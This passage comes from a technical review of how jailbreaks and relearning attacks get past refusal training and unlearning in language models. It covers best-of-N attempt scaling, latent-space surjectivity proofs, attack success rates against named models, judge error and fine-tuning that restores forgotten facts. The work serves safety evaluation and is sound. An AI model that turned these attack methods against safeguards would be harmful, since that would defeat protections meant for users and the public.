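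The other assumption is that every new sentence adds at least β, and Wolf and colleagues show that they can weaken it. The evidence per sentence may shrink as the prompt grows, as long as the total still grows without limit. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses such a formula, with the evidence for a persona growing as a power of the amount of context, and reports that it gives good predictions of when the persona takes over. If the total after n sentences were 5√n instead of 5n, the attack in the earlier example would need about 19 sentences rather than 4.3. Squaring α would then raise the length to 63, so better training would give more protection than the original theorem implies.

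A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, so a prompt that would work in theory may be too long to fit. At the measured values this hardly matters, because eight sentences fit in any current model's context window. It would matter if evidence built up much more slowly. For example, if the total evidence from n sentences were 5 times the tenth root of n, a prompt that filled a 10,000-sentence context window would supply only 12.6, not enough to overcome a log 1/α of 18.

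Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the model's next sentence, which is long enough for a rude remark but too short for a laboratory procedure. Wolf and colleagues note that one could use paragraphs as the unit instead, with different values of α and β.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the bad component contains accurate knowledge. A prompt can get a model to describe a procedure it never learned, but the description will be wrong. The theorem is therefore most relevant to refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in place. After unlearning, a prompt that gets the model to answer, but only incorrectly, has not revealed any leftover knowledge.

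### An input for every output

Jiang and Haghtalab need no mixture. They ask whether a network is *surjective*, which means that every possible output has at least one input that leads to it. Their answer depends on a design feature called pre-layer normalization, which most current language models use in some form. Each block of the network makes a copy of its input x, rescales the copy to a standard size, does its computation f on the copy, and adds the result to the original:

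g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

LN stands for the rescaling. The rescaled copy has a maximum size, so the block's own contribution, f(LN(x)), does too. The original x has no size limit.

An example with single numbers shows why this is enough. Suppose a block adds to its input an amount that always lies between −3 and 3 and changes smoothly with the input, and the desired output is 100. An input of 97 gives an output of at most 100, and an input of 103 gives an output of at least 100. Because the output changes smoothly, some input from 97 to 103 must give exactly 100. Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, so Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the standard extension of this argument to many dimensions. They then work backward through the stack, finding an input to the last block that produces the target, then an input to the block before it that produces that first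 input, and so on down to the embeddings.

The proof depends very little on the weights, so no amount of safety training changes the conclusion. The conclusion is also stronger than the fact that a softmax never gives a token zero probability. For any token whose embedding is distinct enough from the others, some input makes that token the most probable, so greedy decoding would choose it.

Jiang and Haghtalab tried this on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Their targets were 25 strings of random words and 20 sentences of up to 37 words from *New York Times* articles published in 2025. For each token of the target, they adjusted one input embedding until the output at that position matched. The search succeeded for all 45 targets and took about ten seconds per token on one graphics processor. GPT-2 cannot have seen the news sentences in training, so Jiang and Haghtalab warn against concluding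 that a model memorized a text just because someone extracted it, especially with unusual inputs.

### What the attacker has to bring

To repeat this, an attacker needs direct control over the embeddings, so the user of a hosted chatbot can't carry out this kind of latent-space attack. A typed prompt can use only the embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary, and the embeddings that the search finds usually lie somewhere between those. Testers also use optimized embeddings to audit models.

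The GPT-2 search also supplied an input for every output token, whereas a chatbot feeds each token it produces back in as the next input. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that surjectivity fails in that setting after two steps. Each block adds a limited amount to its input, so the second output vector always lies within a fixed distance of the first, and the model cannot produce pairs of vectors that are further apart. The surjectivity theorem therefore gives no guarantee for ordinary generation, although this result does not identify any text that the model cannot write, because many different vectors decode to the same token.

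An attacker can search for an input that produces a given text only if they already have that text. Jiang and Haghtalab compare the attack to asking a model to repeat something, and accept that it cannot reveal private details or weapons knowledge that the attacker lacks. They also note that even a function that returns its input unchanged is surjective. A never-trained comparison model would produce the text just as surely, so the result is not evidence that anything survived a defense.

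If an attacker forces only the opening of an answer, such as "Sure, the answer is", the model may go on to give information the attacker did not have. The theorem covers only the opening phrase. The rest depends on the information the model contains, which can differ between the defended model and the comparison model. The danger is also greater where the output is an action. Jiang and Haghtalab prove a version of the theorem for a type of robot controller, showing that almost any sequence of movements can be produced by some sequence of sensor readings. Someone who wants a drone to hit a building may already know the path and only need the drone to follow it.

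### How much a prompt can reach

Text prompts cannot produce every possible answer if they are shorter than the answers and each prompt gives only one answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens and 10^150 possible answers of 30 tokens. Greedy decoding gives each prompt one answer, so at most one in 10^50 of those answers can come from any prompt of that length.

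Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, extend this count to attackers who control the embeddings. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so embeddings that are close enough together have the same effect. If the embeddings have d dimensions and stay within a radius r, and δ is the smallest difference that matters, then m of them can lead to at most

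(1 + 2r/δ)^(d·m)

different outputs. This number is enormous but finite, while the number of possible texts multiplies with every added token. The length up to which most texts are within reach therefore grows at most in proportion to m, and beyond it the share of reachable texts shrinks exponentially. With an additional assumption about precision, Meyer and colleagues show that every model has such a limit even when the prompt can be of any length.

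This does not contradict the GPT-2 result. Jiang and Haghtalab treat embeddings as exact numbers and supply one for each output token, whereas Meyer and colleagues ask how much text a model will write from a few of them. Meyer and colleagues could not search all text prompts, so they tested their prediction with one to five optimized embeddings on models with up to 3 billion weights. Success stayed high up to a certain output length and then dropped sharply, and that length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of embeddings. Their formula overestimated the growth, by a factor of about 8 to 20 in its simplest form. They also trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. The models copied short strings almost perfectly but failed abruptly beyond a certain length, so even asking a model to repeat a text does not always work.

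This offers developers little reassurance, because nearly all of the texts that no prompt can produce are gibberish. In the same experiments, prompts could produce longer texts when those texts came from books than when they were random strings. An attacker who wants a working procedure can also use any of a huge number of wordings. Meyer and colleagues count exact texts, while Wolf and colleagues score kinds of behavior, so both can be right about the same model.

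### Finding the prompt

Knowing that a prompt exists is of little use to someone who cannot find it. Wolf and colleagues come closest to giving a method for finding one. Their proof describes how to write the prompt, but this requires text from the bad component, which they approximated with a fine-tuned copy of the model they were attacking. The finished prompt is plain text that any user could send, but preparing it took access to the model's weights. The experiment does not establish that a fine-tuned copy of a different model would work as well.

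Jiang and Haghtalab warn developers not to rely on the difficulty of searching for a prompt. A problem can be intractable in the worst case but easy in many others, and an attacker needs only some harmful requests to succeed. The two researchers take the steady supply of new jailbreaks as a sign that computation rarely limits attackers. None of the theorems shows how hard the search is for a particular model, so researchers measure how the success rate rises over many attempts.

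Random testing can't settle whether a prompt can always bring a behavior back, either. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) borrow the *reachable set* from control theory, the engineering of steering machines. Here it means the set of outcomes users can reach by prompting, and the paper works out how many sampled prompts it takes to map that set. They found that control by prompting is fragile and varies a good deal with the model and the task, even when the goal is harmless.

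Their formula also shows how strong the evidence from a clean test is. A tester who sorts answers into harmful and harmless needs 367 random prompts to be 95% sure of seeing any kind of answer that at least one prompt in a hundred produces. For a kind that only one prompt in a million produces, the tester needs about 3.7 million. An attacker who builds a prompt deliberately, as Wolf and colleagues did, may get one that random sampling would almost never produce.

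## How success grows with the number of attempts

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again. Chatbots usually sample their answers at random, so the same request may get a refusal nine times and an answer the tenth. In *best-of-N* sampling, the attacker makes N attempts at each request and needs only one to work. The number of attempts needed directly measures how hard a behavior is to find. A success rate that stops rising as N grows could be a sign that some behaviors are absent.

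Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made small random changes to the spelling and capitalization of each request before every attempt. They found no significant link between the changes that worked and the content of the request. They also showed the models successful and failed variants, and the models identified no difference between them. So it is reasonable, as a first approximation, to treat the attempts as independent draws with the same chance of success.

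### From one attempt to many

Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a given request succeeds. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Some requests are much easier than others, and the success rate for a whole test set is the average over its requests:

ASR(N) = average of [ 1 − (1 − p)^N ]

The average p is not enough to work out how success grows with the number of attempts. In the table, a single attempt works 10% of the time whether all requests are equally hard or their difficulty varies, but the success rates soon differ as the number of attempts increases.

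| Attempts per request | p = 10% for every request | p varies, with a mean of 10% | As before, but p = 0 for 30% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| 9 | 61% | 50% | 35% |
| 91 | 99.99% | 91% | 64% |
| 891 | 100% | 99% | 69% |

Where p varies, the table uses a *Beta distribution*, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density at p is proportional to

p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1)

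and its mean is a/(a + b). With a = 1 and b = 9, small values of p are the most common. Averaging (1 − p)^N over a Beta distribution with a = 1 gives b/(b + N), which is the share of requests that are still unbroken after N attempts. For b = 9 that is 9/10 after one attempt, 9/100 after 91 and 9/900 after 891.

If every request had the same p, each further attempt would break the same fraction of the remaining requests, and the number left unbroken would fall exponentially. When p varies, the attacker tends to break the easy requests first and is left with the hard ones. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN), which is nearly 1 if p is far below 1/N and nearly 0 if p is far above it. After N attempts, the unbroken requests are therefore roughly those with p below 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with p below a small number x is proportional to x^a. Substituting 1/N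 for x gives an unbroken share proportional to N^(−a), which is a power law.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive the full formula for large N:

1 − ASR(N) ≈ [ Γ(a + b) / Γ(b) ] · N^(−a)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a = 1 and b = 9 the bracket equals 9, so about 9/N of the requests are unbroken. The exponent a depends on how many requests have a p close to zero. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the unbroken share to a tenth when a = 1, but only to about half when a = 0.3.

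Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and used the Beta model to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Across three attacks, two models and two automated judges, the predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, was off by 12 points.

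The simpler method fails because it treats hard-to-find successes as absent. If a request fails in all 100 attempts, the method sets p to zero and predicts that no later attempt will work. For random spelling changes against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, it predicted a success rate of 77% after 1,000 attempts. The Beta model predicted 89%, and the measured rate was 93%.

### What absence would look like

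A Beta distribution puts no requests at exactly p = 0, so it always predicts 100% success in the end. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of the requests has p = 0 and the rest follow the Beta distribution:

ASR(N) = (1 − π) · [ 1 − C · N^(−a) ]

C is the same constant as before. As N grows, the success rate approaches 1 − π. If 30% of requests can never succeed, the ceiling is 70%, as in the last column of the table.

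A model that samples from its full range of tokens never has a p of exactly zero. But under the comparison definition, p only has to be as low as in a never-trained model. For a long technical procedure, that may be too low to distinguish from zero, in which case absence would appear in practice as a ceiling.

But a success rate can level off for other reasons. Feng and colleagues mention safety filters, which can block a request without changing anything in the model. The attack may also run out of new prompts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes several attacks that use a short list of fixed templates, each tried once with no randomness in the answer. One list of eight succeeded on 56.5% of 200 requests to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and more attempts could not have raised that rate because there were no more templates. Best-of-N sampling succeeded on 96% of the same requests within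 100 attempts. So for at least 39.5% of the requests, the templates failed even though the model could still answer.

Repeating one wording can make an attack's maximum success rate look lower than it is, even when the answers are random. Suppose that half of all wordings of a request succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. An attacker who picks one wording and repeats it ten times succeeds about 45% of the time, and more repetitions can't raise that above 50%. Trying ten different wordings once each succeeds about 65% of the time, and the rate approaches 100% as the attacker tries more wordings.

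Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found an extreme case in their own experiment. One of their attacks always produced the same prompt, and they had set the model to give its most probable answer, so all hundred attempts were identical. Each answer looked normal on its own. They reran everything with random sampling and now recommend reporting how many of the N answers are distinct.

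In the corrected experiment, Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests on three defended open models, and succeeded at least once on 67%, 22% and 15% of the requests. Because so many requests never succeeded, they added a share of requests with p = 0 to the Beta model. The fit was poor. The model gave 55%, 19% and 9% for 100 attempts, the data it was supposed to describe. For 1,000 attempts it gave 64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4%, all lower than the rates already measured after 100.

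They attribute this to a mixture of requests, some of which succeeded on nearly every attempt and many of which rarely succeeded. A single Beta distribution cannot describe this mixture, at least with their fitting method, which was simpler than the one Feng and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues drew no conclusion about budgets above 100. Success rates were still rising at 100, so adding the zero term is not evidence that any behavior was absent.

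### What a failed test can rule out

If a request fails 100 times in a row, p could still be as high as 3.6%. This is the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval, the value of p at which 100 straight failures would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 3.6%

A tester who only wants an upper limit can allow 5% instead, which gives a limit of 3.0%. An attacker with p = 3% would need about 33 attempts on average, so neither limit establishes absence.

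The test is weaker still for rarer successes. If p = 0.1%, 100 attempts all fail about 90% of the time, and 1,000 attempts produce at least one success only about 63% of the time. A tester needs about 3,700 failures in a row on a single request to bring the upper end of the 95% interval down to 0.1%. For a set of 400 requests, a person or an automated grader would have to judge nearly 1.5 million answers.

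More attempts can't prove that p, the chance of success per attempt, is zero, because a very small p looks the same as zero until the number of attempts approaches 1/p. Suppose that 70% of requests are easy and the other 30% have p = 0. After 10,000 attempts at each request, the success rate is 70%. If the hard 30% have p = one in a million instead, the rate is 70.3%. The two cases clearly separate only after a million attempts, when the rates are 70% and 89%.

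If 30 requests each fail 100 times, the tester can pool the 3,000 failures and say that the requests' average p is probably no more than about 0.1%. But one request could still have a p of 3%, and the pooled result does not show whether any of the others has a p of zero.

Results for a strong defense are also noisy. On the model where Zhang and colleagues broke 15 of 100 requests, only 22 of the 10,000 attempts worked. When they repeated the experiment with different random numbers and on different hardware, nearly the same share of attempts worked, but the successes were spread over 8 requests. A reader could easily mistake the drop from 15 to 8 for an improvement in the defense.

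### The dispute over the shape of the curve

Testers who can't make a million attempts have to extrapolate, so the shape of the curve matters. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues proposed an empirical rule that −log ASR(N) falls as a power of N. When the success rate is close to 100%, −log ASR(N) is almost equal to the unbroken share, so the rule agrees with the Beta model. The Beta model also explains why the exponent should differ between attacks, models and judges, since each combination has its own spread of p.

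Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack changes the form of the curve. They add a text, optimized in advance to weaken refusals, to every request, and find that the unbroken share then falls as

C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

The power law remains, but the exponential factor soon dominates. In their theorem, μ depends on the safest requests in the population. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law is left. If the attack gives even the safest request a minimum chance p_min, then μ = −log(1 − p_min). With a p_min of 1%, for example, fewer than one request in 20,000 can remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues saw the exponential pattern in Llama 3.2 3B, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law under attack.

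A positive μ would mean that no behavior is out of the attack's reach, so there would be no ceiling. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) doubts that the exponential pattern shows this. Every test set is finite, so it has a hardest request. Once the attacker has broken all the others, the remaining curve is (1 − p)^N for that request, divided by the size of the set, which is exponential whatever the population looks like. In his data, the curve bent at a larger N when he included more requests, as this explanation predicts.

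Biroli also disputes the power law itself. He borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which every request has a barrier of height E that each attempt gets over with probability e^(−E). The heights follow a bell curve across requests. Very high barriers are then so rare that the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts eventually falls faster than any fixed power of N. The exponent should keep growing with N, and it did, from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred. Doubling the attempts cuts the unbroken share by 7% at an exponent of 0.1 and by 75% at an exponent of 2.

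He fitted his model to small experiments with at most 100 variants of each request, then made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on two Qwen models. His predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model of Feng and colleagues. This is the longest test of the three accounts, so his curve has the best support for plain random variation. But he used models with at most 9 billion weights, and most of his attempts added random noise to the input embeddings, which a user of a hosted model cannot do. A smaller check with ordinary spelling changes gave the same general pattern with different numbers.

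He did not test the optimized texts that Halder and colleagues used. Running them on increasingly large sets of requests would help decide between the two explanations. If the bend comes from the finite set, it should move to larger budgets as the set grows. If the attack gives every request a minimum chance of success, the bend should stay roughly where it is.

The dispute matters less for the question of absence, because none of the three curves has a ceiling. Each predicts that a patient attacker will eventually succeed on every request, and they disagree only about how many attempts this takes. Biroli's measurements also suggest how much refusal training changes the odds. With the same amount of noise, the typical chance of success per attempt was about 49% for the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 7B and about 1.2% for the chat version. The chance is much lower but not zero, which fits the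 argument by Wolf and colleagues that such training makes bad behavior improbable without eliminating it.

### When a success is not a success

All of these measurements depend on a judge, usually another language model, that classifies answers as harmful or harmless. Its mistakes accumulate with the number of attempts. Suppose a model cannot produce harmful answers, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of the answers it gives. After 100 attempts per request, the judge will have flagged at least one answer for 63% of the requests, and after 1,000 attempts, for practically all of them. The measured success rate would therefore approach 100% even though the harmful behavior is absent.

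Real judges can be worse than this. On the same set of answers, one of Biroli's judges flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other 0.3%. A human who checked the flagged answers blind found that 14% of the first judge's were harmful, compared with 79% of the second's. By the first judge's verdicts, each of the 400 requests succeeded at least 90 times in 10,000 attempts on the smaller Qwen model. When Biroli required both judges to agree, 39 requests never succeeded.

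Those 39 are nearly a tenth of the set. They could reflect a ceiling of about 90%, or they could have needed more attempts. Biroli treats them as unfinished measurements. After 10,000 failures, p is probably below 0.04%, but how far below is unknown. Under the stricter verdicts, his model predicted the unbroken share well even though it has no term for p = 0, so a ceiling isn't needed to explain these failures.

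*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar problem for requests repeated without changes. The success rate was 100% when every answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 50% under a stricter judge, and 42% when the researchers read the answers informally. The paper does not establish how much of the gain from repetition comes from real answers that the model rarely gives, and how much from incoherent text that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

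Even a correct verdict of success may be weak evidence of danger. Zhang and colleagues graded the successful answers from the model they had jailbroken on 67 of 100 requests. Only 24 of those 67 requests had produced any answer with specific, usable instructions. When they gave the same answers to two different judges, the success rates after 100 attempts also differed by up to 58 percentage points.

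The most direct check is to run a never-trained comparison model through the same attempts and the same judge. False alarms would raise its success rate too, although their rate may differ between the models. If attacks succeed more often on the defended model than on the comparison model, that is better evidence that the defended model retained something. None of these best-of-N jailbreak experiments included such a comparison. This matters less for refusal training than it would for unlearning, because refusal training is not meant to remove knowledge.

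### Comparing attacks and defenses at the same budget

A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, and comparing rates measured at different budgets can rank attacks wrongly. He et al. compared best-of-N on Llama 3.1 8B with TAP, an attack that uses a second language model to search for better prompts. With five attempts per request, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and best-of-N on 43.5%. With 100 attempts, best-of-N succeeded on 96% and TAP on 91.5%. Feng et al. found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1 mini, where random spelling changes were at first less successful than an attack that appends generated text but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt.

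A defense can look good for the same reason. Suppose one defense lowers p from 50% to 5% for every request. A single-attempt test shows a tenfold improvement, but after 100 attempts the attack success rate is still above 99%. A second defense reduces p to zero for half of the requests and leaves it at 50% for the rest. It looks much worse in the single-attempt test, at 25%, but only this defense has made anything absent, and its attack success rate never exceeds 50% however many attempts are made.

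He and colleagues propose giving every attack the same number of calls to the target model. They argue that every prompt-based attack has to call the target, that testers can count the calls exactly, and that calls are what providers actually limit, since a user who keeps sending harmful requests may lose the account. They object to the main alternative, counting all the computation an attack uses, because nobody outside the company knows how much computation a closed model needs and because an attacker cannot freely trade computation for access.

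Counting only calls to the target model understates the computation some attacks need. ReNeLLM, the most effective attack in He and colleagues' comparison, succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average across five models and needed only 3.9 target calls per request. But it has another model rewrite the prompt, often many times, before it contacts the target, so He and colleagues report calls to the attacker's own model separately. Total computation is probably the better measure for an attacker who has downloaded the weights, since they face no account limits.

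The same number of calls can give different results depending on how an attack uses them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found that changing both the number of attempts and their arrangement reversed the order of two attacks. Biroli proves that in his setting, for any given request, trying N different variants once each is at least as effective as getting N answers to a single variant. Attacks like TAP can learn from earlier answers, so their p changes from one attempt to the next. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N with a fixed p therefore does not describe them, and neither the Beta model nor Biroli's barriers are a safe basis for predicting how they will do with more calls.

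Comparing attacks at equal budgets also makes it easier to tell when a low success rate reflects a weak attack rather than a robust model. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, best-of-N reached a 54.5% success rate within 100 calls, while ReNeLLM reached 98.5%. He et al. combined several of the less resource-intensive techniques and succeeded on 85% of requests to the more recent GPT-5 within 20 calls.

### Repeated questions to an unlearned model

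Tests of unlearning often ask each question once and check whether the model gives the forgotten answer. Sampling more answers can change the result. LUNAR is an unlearning method that retrains a single weight matrix so that the model responds to questions about forgotten material with replies such as "I don't know". In an informal experiment, a Llama 2 7B model modified with LUNAR gave the forgotten answer to about 5% of questions about a set of made-up contracts when asked each question once. With 16 samples per question, it gave the forgotten answer at least once for about 30% of the questions.

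If every question had the same 5% chance, 16 samples would have succeeded on 56% of them. So the questions must differ, but these two numbers do not show whether some answers were gone. 32% of the questions might have had a p of about 16% and the rest a p of zero, in which case the success rate would level off at 32%. A Beta distribution with a ≈ 0.2 and b ≈ 4 fits the same two numbers but predicts a rate of about 70% after 1,000 samples. A longer run could distinguish between the two.

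Repeated sampling results need more caution when testing for facts than for refusals, because more attempts also give a guessing model more chances to be right. A model that picks at random among four possible answers has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 tries. The contracts were fictional, which makes lucky guesses less likely, but they are still possible for short or predictable answers. The experiment did not include a model that had never seen the contracts, which would have shown how many lucky guesses to expect.

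An attacker also has to recognize the right answer. Someone who asks for a forbidden recipe can see whether the model refused, but someone who asks for a date and gets several different ones may not know which is correct. The success rate after N samples therefore overstates what the second person learns, unless the correct date comes up more often than any other or they can check it.

An attacker who can check answers and change the weights can train the model to succeed more often. In the same experiment, five passes of further training that rewarded close matches to the forgotten answers raised the single-try success rate from 5% to 60%. The rewards carry some information about the right answers, so the model could have learned some of them from the training itself. But this kind of training mainly strengthens answers that the model already gives occasionally, so even a small p matters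 if an attacker can change the weights.

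## Relearning tests of unlearned models

In a *relearning attack*, a tester fine-tunes an unlearned model, often briefly, and checks whether the lost knowledge returns. The attack requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. It usually elicits more knowledge than prompting does, but the result is hard to interpret because fine-tuning can also add knowledge the model never had. Since 2024, researchers have designed tests that distinguish restored knowledge from newly added knowledge, and most unlearning methods have failed them.

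### Gradient difference and RMU

*Gradient difference* combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. It adjusts the weights to minimize

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

Here L_forget and L_retain are the ordinary training losses on the two sets, and α weights the retain loss. The loss on a text is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. This loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so training can always improve the first term by damaging the model further. *Negative preference optimization*, or NPO, replaces that term with one whose gradient shrinks once a text has become improbable.

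*Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, works on activations instead of outputs. It picks a layer in the network and trains the model to minimize

L = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

where h stands for the layer's activations in the model under training, h₀ for the same layer's activations in the original model, u for a fixed random direction and c for its size. Text from the forget set comes to produce something like noise at that layer, so the later layers have nothing useful to work with. Other text should produce the same activations as before. Nothing in this objective requires the later layers to lose any knowledge they hold.

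Researchers often test RMU on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Guessing scores 25% on its biology part, WMDP-Bio.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The simplest relearning attack fine-tunes a model on the forget set and then tests it on the same material. The method in *BLADE* (August 2026) does very well on ordinary unlearning tests, but the paper reports that the method's performance suffers after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set. The fine-tuning data contained the answers, so a model never previously trained on them might also have improved at answering the questions.

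Deeb and Roger avoid this by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest. They used four collections, including the years of twentieth-century events, randomly generated birthdays, and a version of WMDP cut from 3,260 questions to 785 to remove overlaps. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all the facts in a collection, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. The unlearning used plain sentences and the retraining used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass just by suppressing one format.

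Their measure is the *recovery rate*:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was above 88% in every test of gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains on wrong answers, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. The rate somewhat overstates recovery because guessing also gets some answers right. If the original model scores 65%, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of 57%, which is still four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original model's score.

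On the event years, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model was only guessing on the retain set, but retraining still brought back much of the forgotten knowledge. So the need to protect other abilities does not explain why RMU failed to remove the facts.

To check that the retraining did not itself teach the test facts, a model that had never seen the random birthdays received the same retraining. It scored at most 31.2%, a little above chance. That figure is the best score across several learning rates and numbers of passes, and picking the best score favors lucky runs.

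They also needed to know whether the test would detect hidden knowledge, so as a positive control they built a model that was certain to contain some. They trained the birthdays into the first half of the network's layers, with the second half frozen, until the model scored 98%. Then they froze the first half and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. This left the weights that stored the birthdays untouched, but the model's score on the targeted birthdays fell to 32%, while it still scored 72% on other people's birthdays. Retraining raised the score on the targeted birthdays from 32% to 92%.

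This control was a hard case, because the model had to hide some birthdays and not others of the same kind. But Deeb and Roger acknowledge that hiding that arises naturally may work differently. If a model hid each fact in a separate part of the network, uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest, and the test would miss them. The design also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which can't be divided into independent pieces.

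### Image classifiers with a true comparison model

Siddiqui and colleagues used models small enough to retrain from scratch. Their main experiments were on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. In one experiment, they tried to make a classifier forget 500 photographs of unusual-looking airplanes. They chose unusual ones because a classifier recognizes an ordinary airplane whether or not it trained on that particular picture, so ordinary pictures could not show whether unlearning had worked.

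A classifier retrained without the 500 pictures to be forgotten labeled slightly less than half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods lowered the original classifier's accuracy on those pictures from near-perfect to about 50%, which looks like complete success. After fine-tuning on the retained pictures alone, the unlearned models returned to nearly 100% on the forgotten pictures, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%.

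This evidence is unusually clean because the fine-tuning included none of the forgotten pictures, and the same fine-tuning did not help a model that had never seen them. One of the methods that failed was *circuit breaking*, which trains a model's activations on unwanted examples away from their original values. But the experiment tested memorized labels in small image models, so it does not establish how much a language model would recover.

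Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far unlearning had moved each model, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its weights. Methods that moved the weights only a little were the easiest to reverse. They also averaged the original and unlearned weights in different proportions. For the easily reversed methods, the mixtures worked well in every proportion, whereas accuracy collapsed partway between the original and the retrained model.

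Two new methods build on this pattern. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model on the retain set, and the other directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both were much harder to reverse than earlier methods, but the resulting models also had some of the lowest accuracies on new pictures.

Other researchers have found that rounding an unlearned language model's weights to lower precision can restore forgotten knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that this happens because unlearning changes each weight so little that rounding can undo the change. Rounding did not restore forgotten knowledge in their own image classifiers.

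But distance can't be the whole explanation, because enough random noise will move any model's weights a long way while destroying everything the model knows. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that, in language models, total distance does not distinguish selective unlearning from random changes or from damage to retained knowledge. It proposes measuring instead whether the changes concentrate on weights that matter for the forget set and spare those that matter for the retain set.

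### Which data brings the knowledge back

An attacker may not have any of the unlearned material. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning on loosely related public text could restore it. They had a Llama 2 model memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn it. They then fine-tuned the model on general facts about the three main characters, which GPT-4 had written and which contained no sentences from the excerpt. The model's completions moved back toward the original wording, and some reproduced it.

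A similar experiment used WMDP questions, with relearning on general background text that did not answer any of them. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade was 5.9 before unlearning, 1.1 after unlearning with gradient difference, and 5.2 after relearning. These grades are weaker evidence than producing an exact name or sentence, because the grading model can give a wrong answer a high grade for being relevant and fluent.

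Hu and colleagues showed how such recovery can work in a smaller experiment. They had a model memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearn them until it never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark", but the model began to produce "Mark" again. When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model produced it in every test after 17 steps of fine-tuning. With three repetitions it did so in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. The unlearning had made both names less probable without removing the association between them, so restoring "Anthony" also helped to restore "Mark".

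Yoon and colleagues found that relearning with data on the unlearned topic loses most of its advantage over less related data when every data set gets the same number of updates and the best score is counted. For the Harry Potter questions, even meaningless Latin filler text worked about as well as text about the books. The BLUR benchmark had found a larger advantage when it compared closely related, loosely related and unrelated fine-tuning data. Its data sets differed in size, so one pass over each gave the models different numbers of updates. BLUR also measured recovery only at the end of the pass, although recovery rose and fell along the way.

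They propose that sentence structure matters more than topic. In their experiment with fictional authors, questions of the same form about other authors had revived the missing names. They compared these with differently worded questions about the forgotten authors themselves, such as where they were born. As a rough measure of shared structure, the researchers used

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

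The questions about other authors scored 0.45, and those about the forgotten authors scored 0.23. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the questions about the forgotten authors restored none of the names, even after many updates, while training on the questions of the same form restored names within a few updates.

A result from the first-name experiment fits this explanation. Hu and colleagues found that English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in every test, but Japanese text ending in the same name restored it in only 9% of tests, no more often than gibberish did.

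Yoon and colleagues tested a remedy based on this explanation. Before unlearning, they had GPT-4o rephrase the forget questions in many ways so that the method could not succeed by suppressing one stock phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning, fine-tuning brought back none of the names, and the model kept more of its other knowledge than after ordinary unlearning. However, the fine-tuning used the original phrasing, which an attacker could also vary.

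### Forgetting that lasts and forgetting that breaks the model

Xu and colleagues (ICML 2026) sort unlearning results by whether the model also got worse at what it should keep and whether relearning undoes the forgetting. The ideal result is lasting loss of the forget set with no other damage. They tested several methods on models such as Yi-6B, a Chinese open model, often with up to 100 unlearning requests in sequence.

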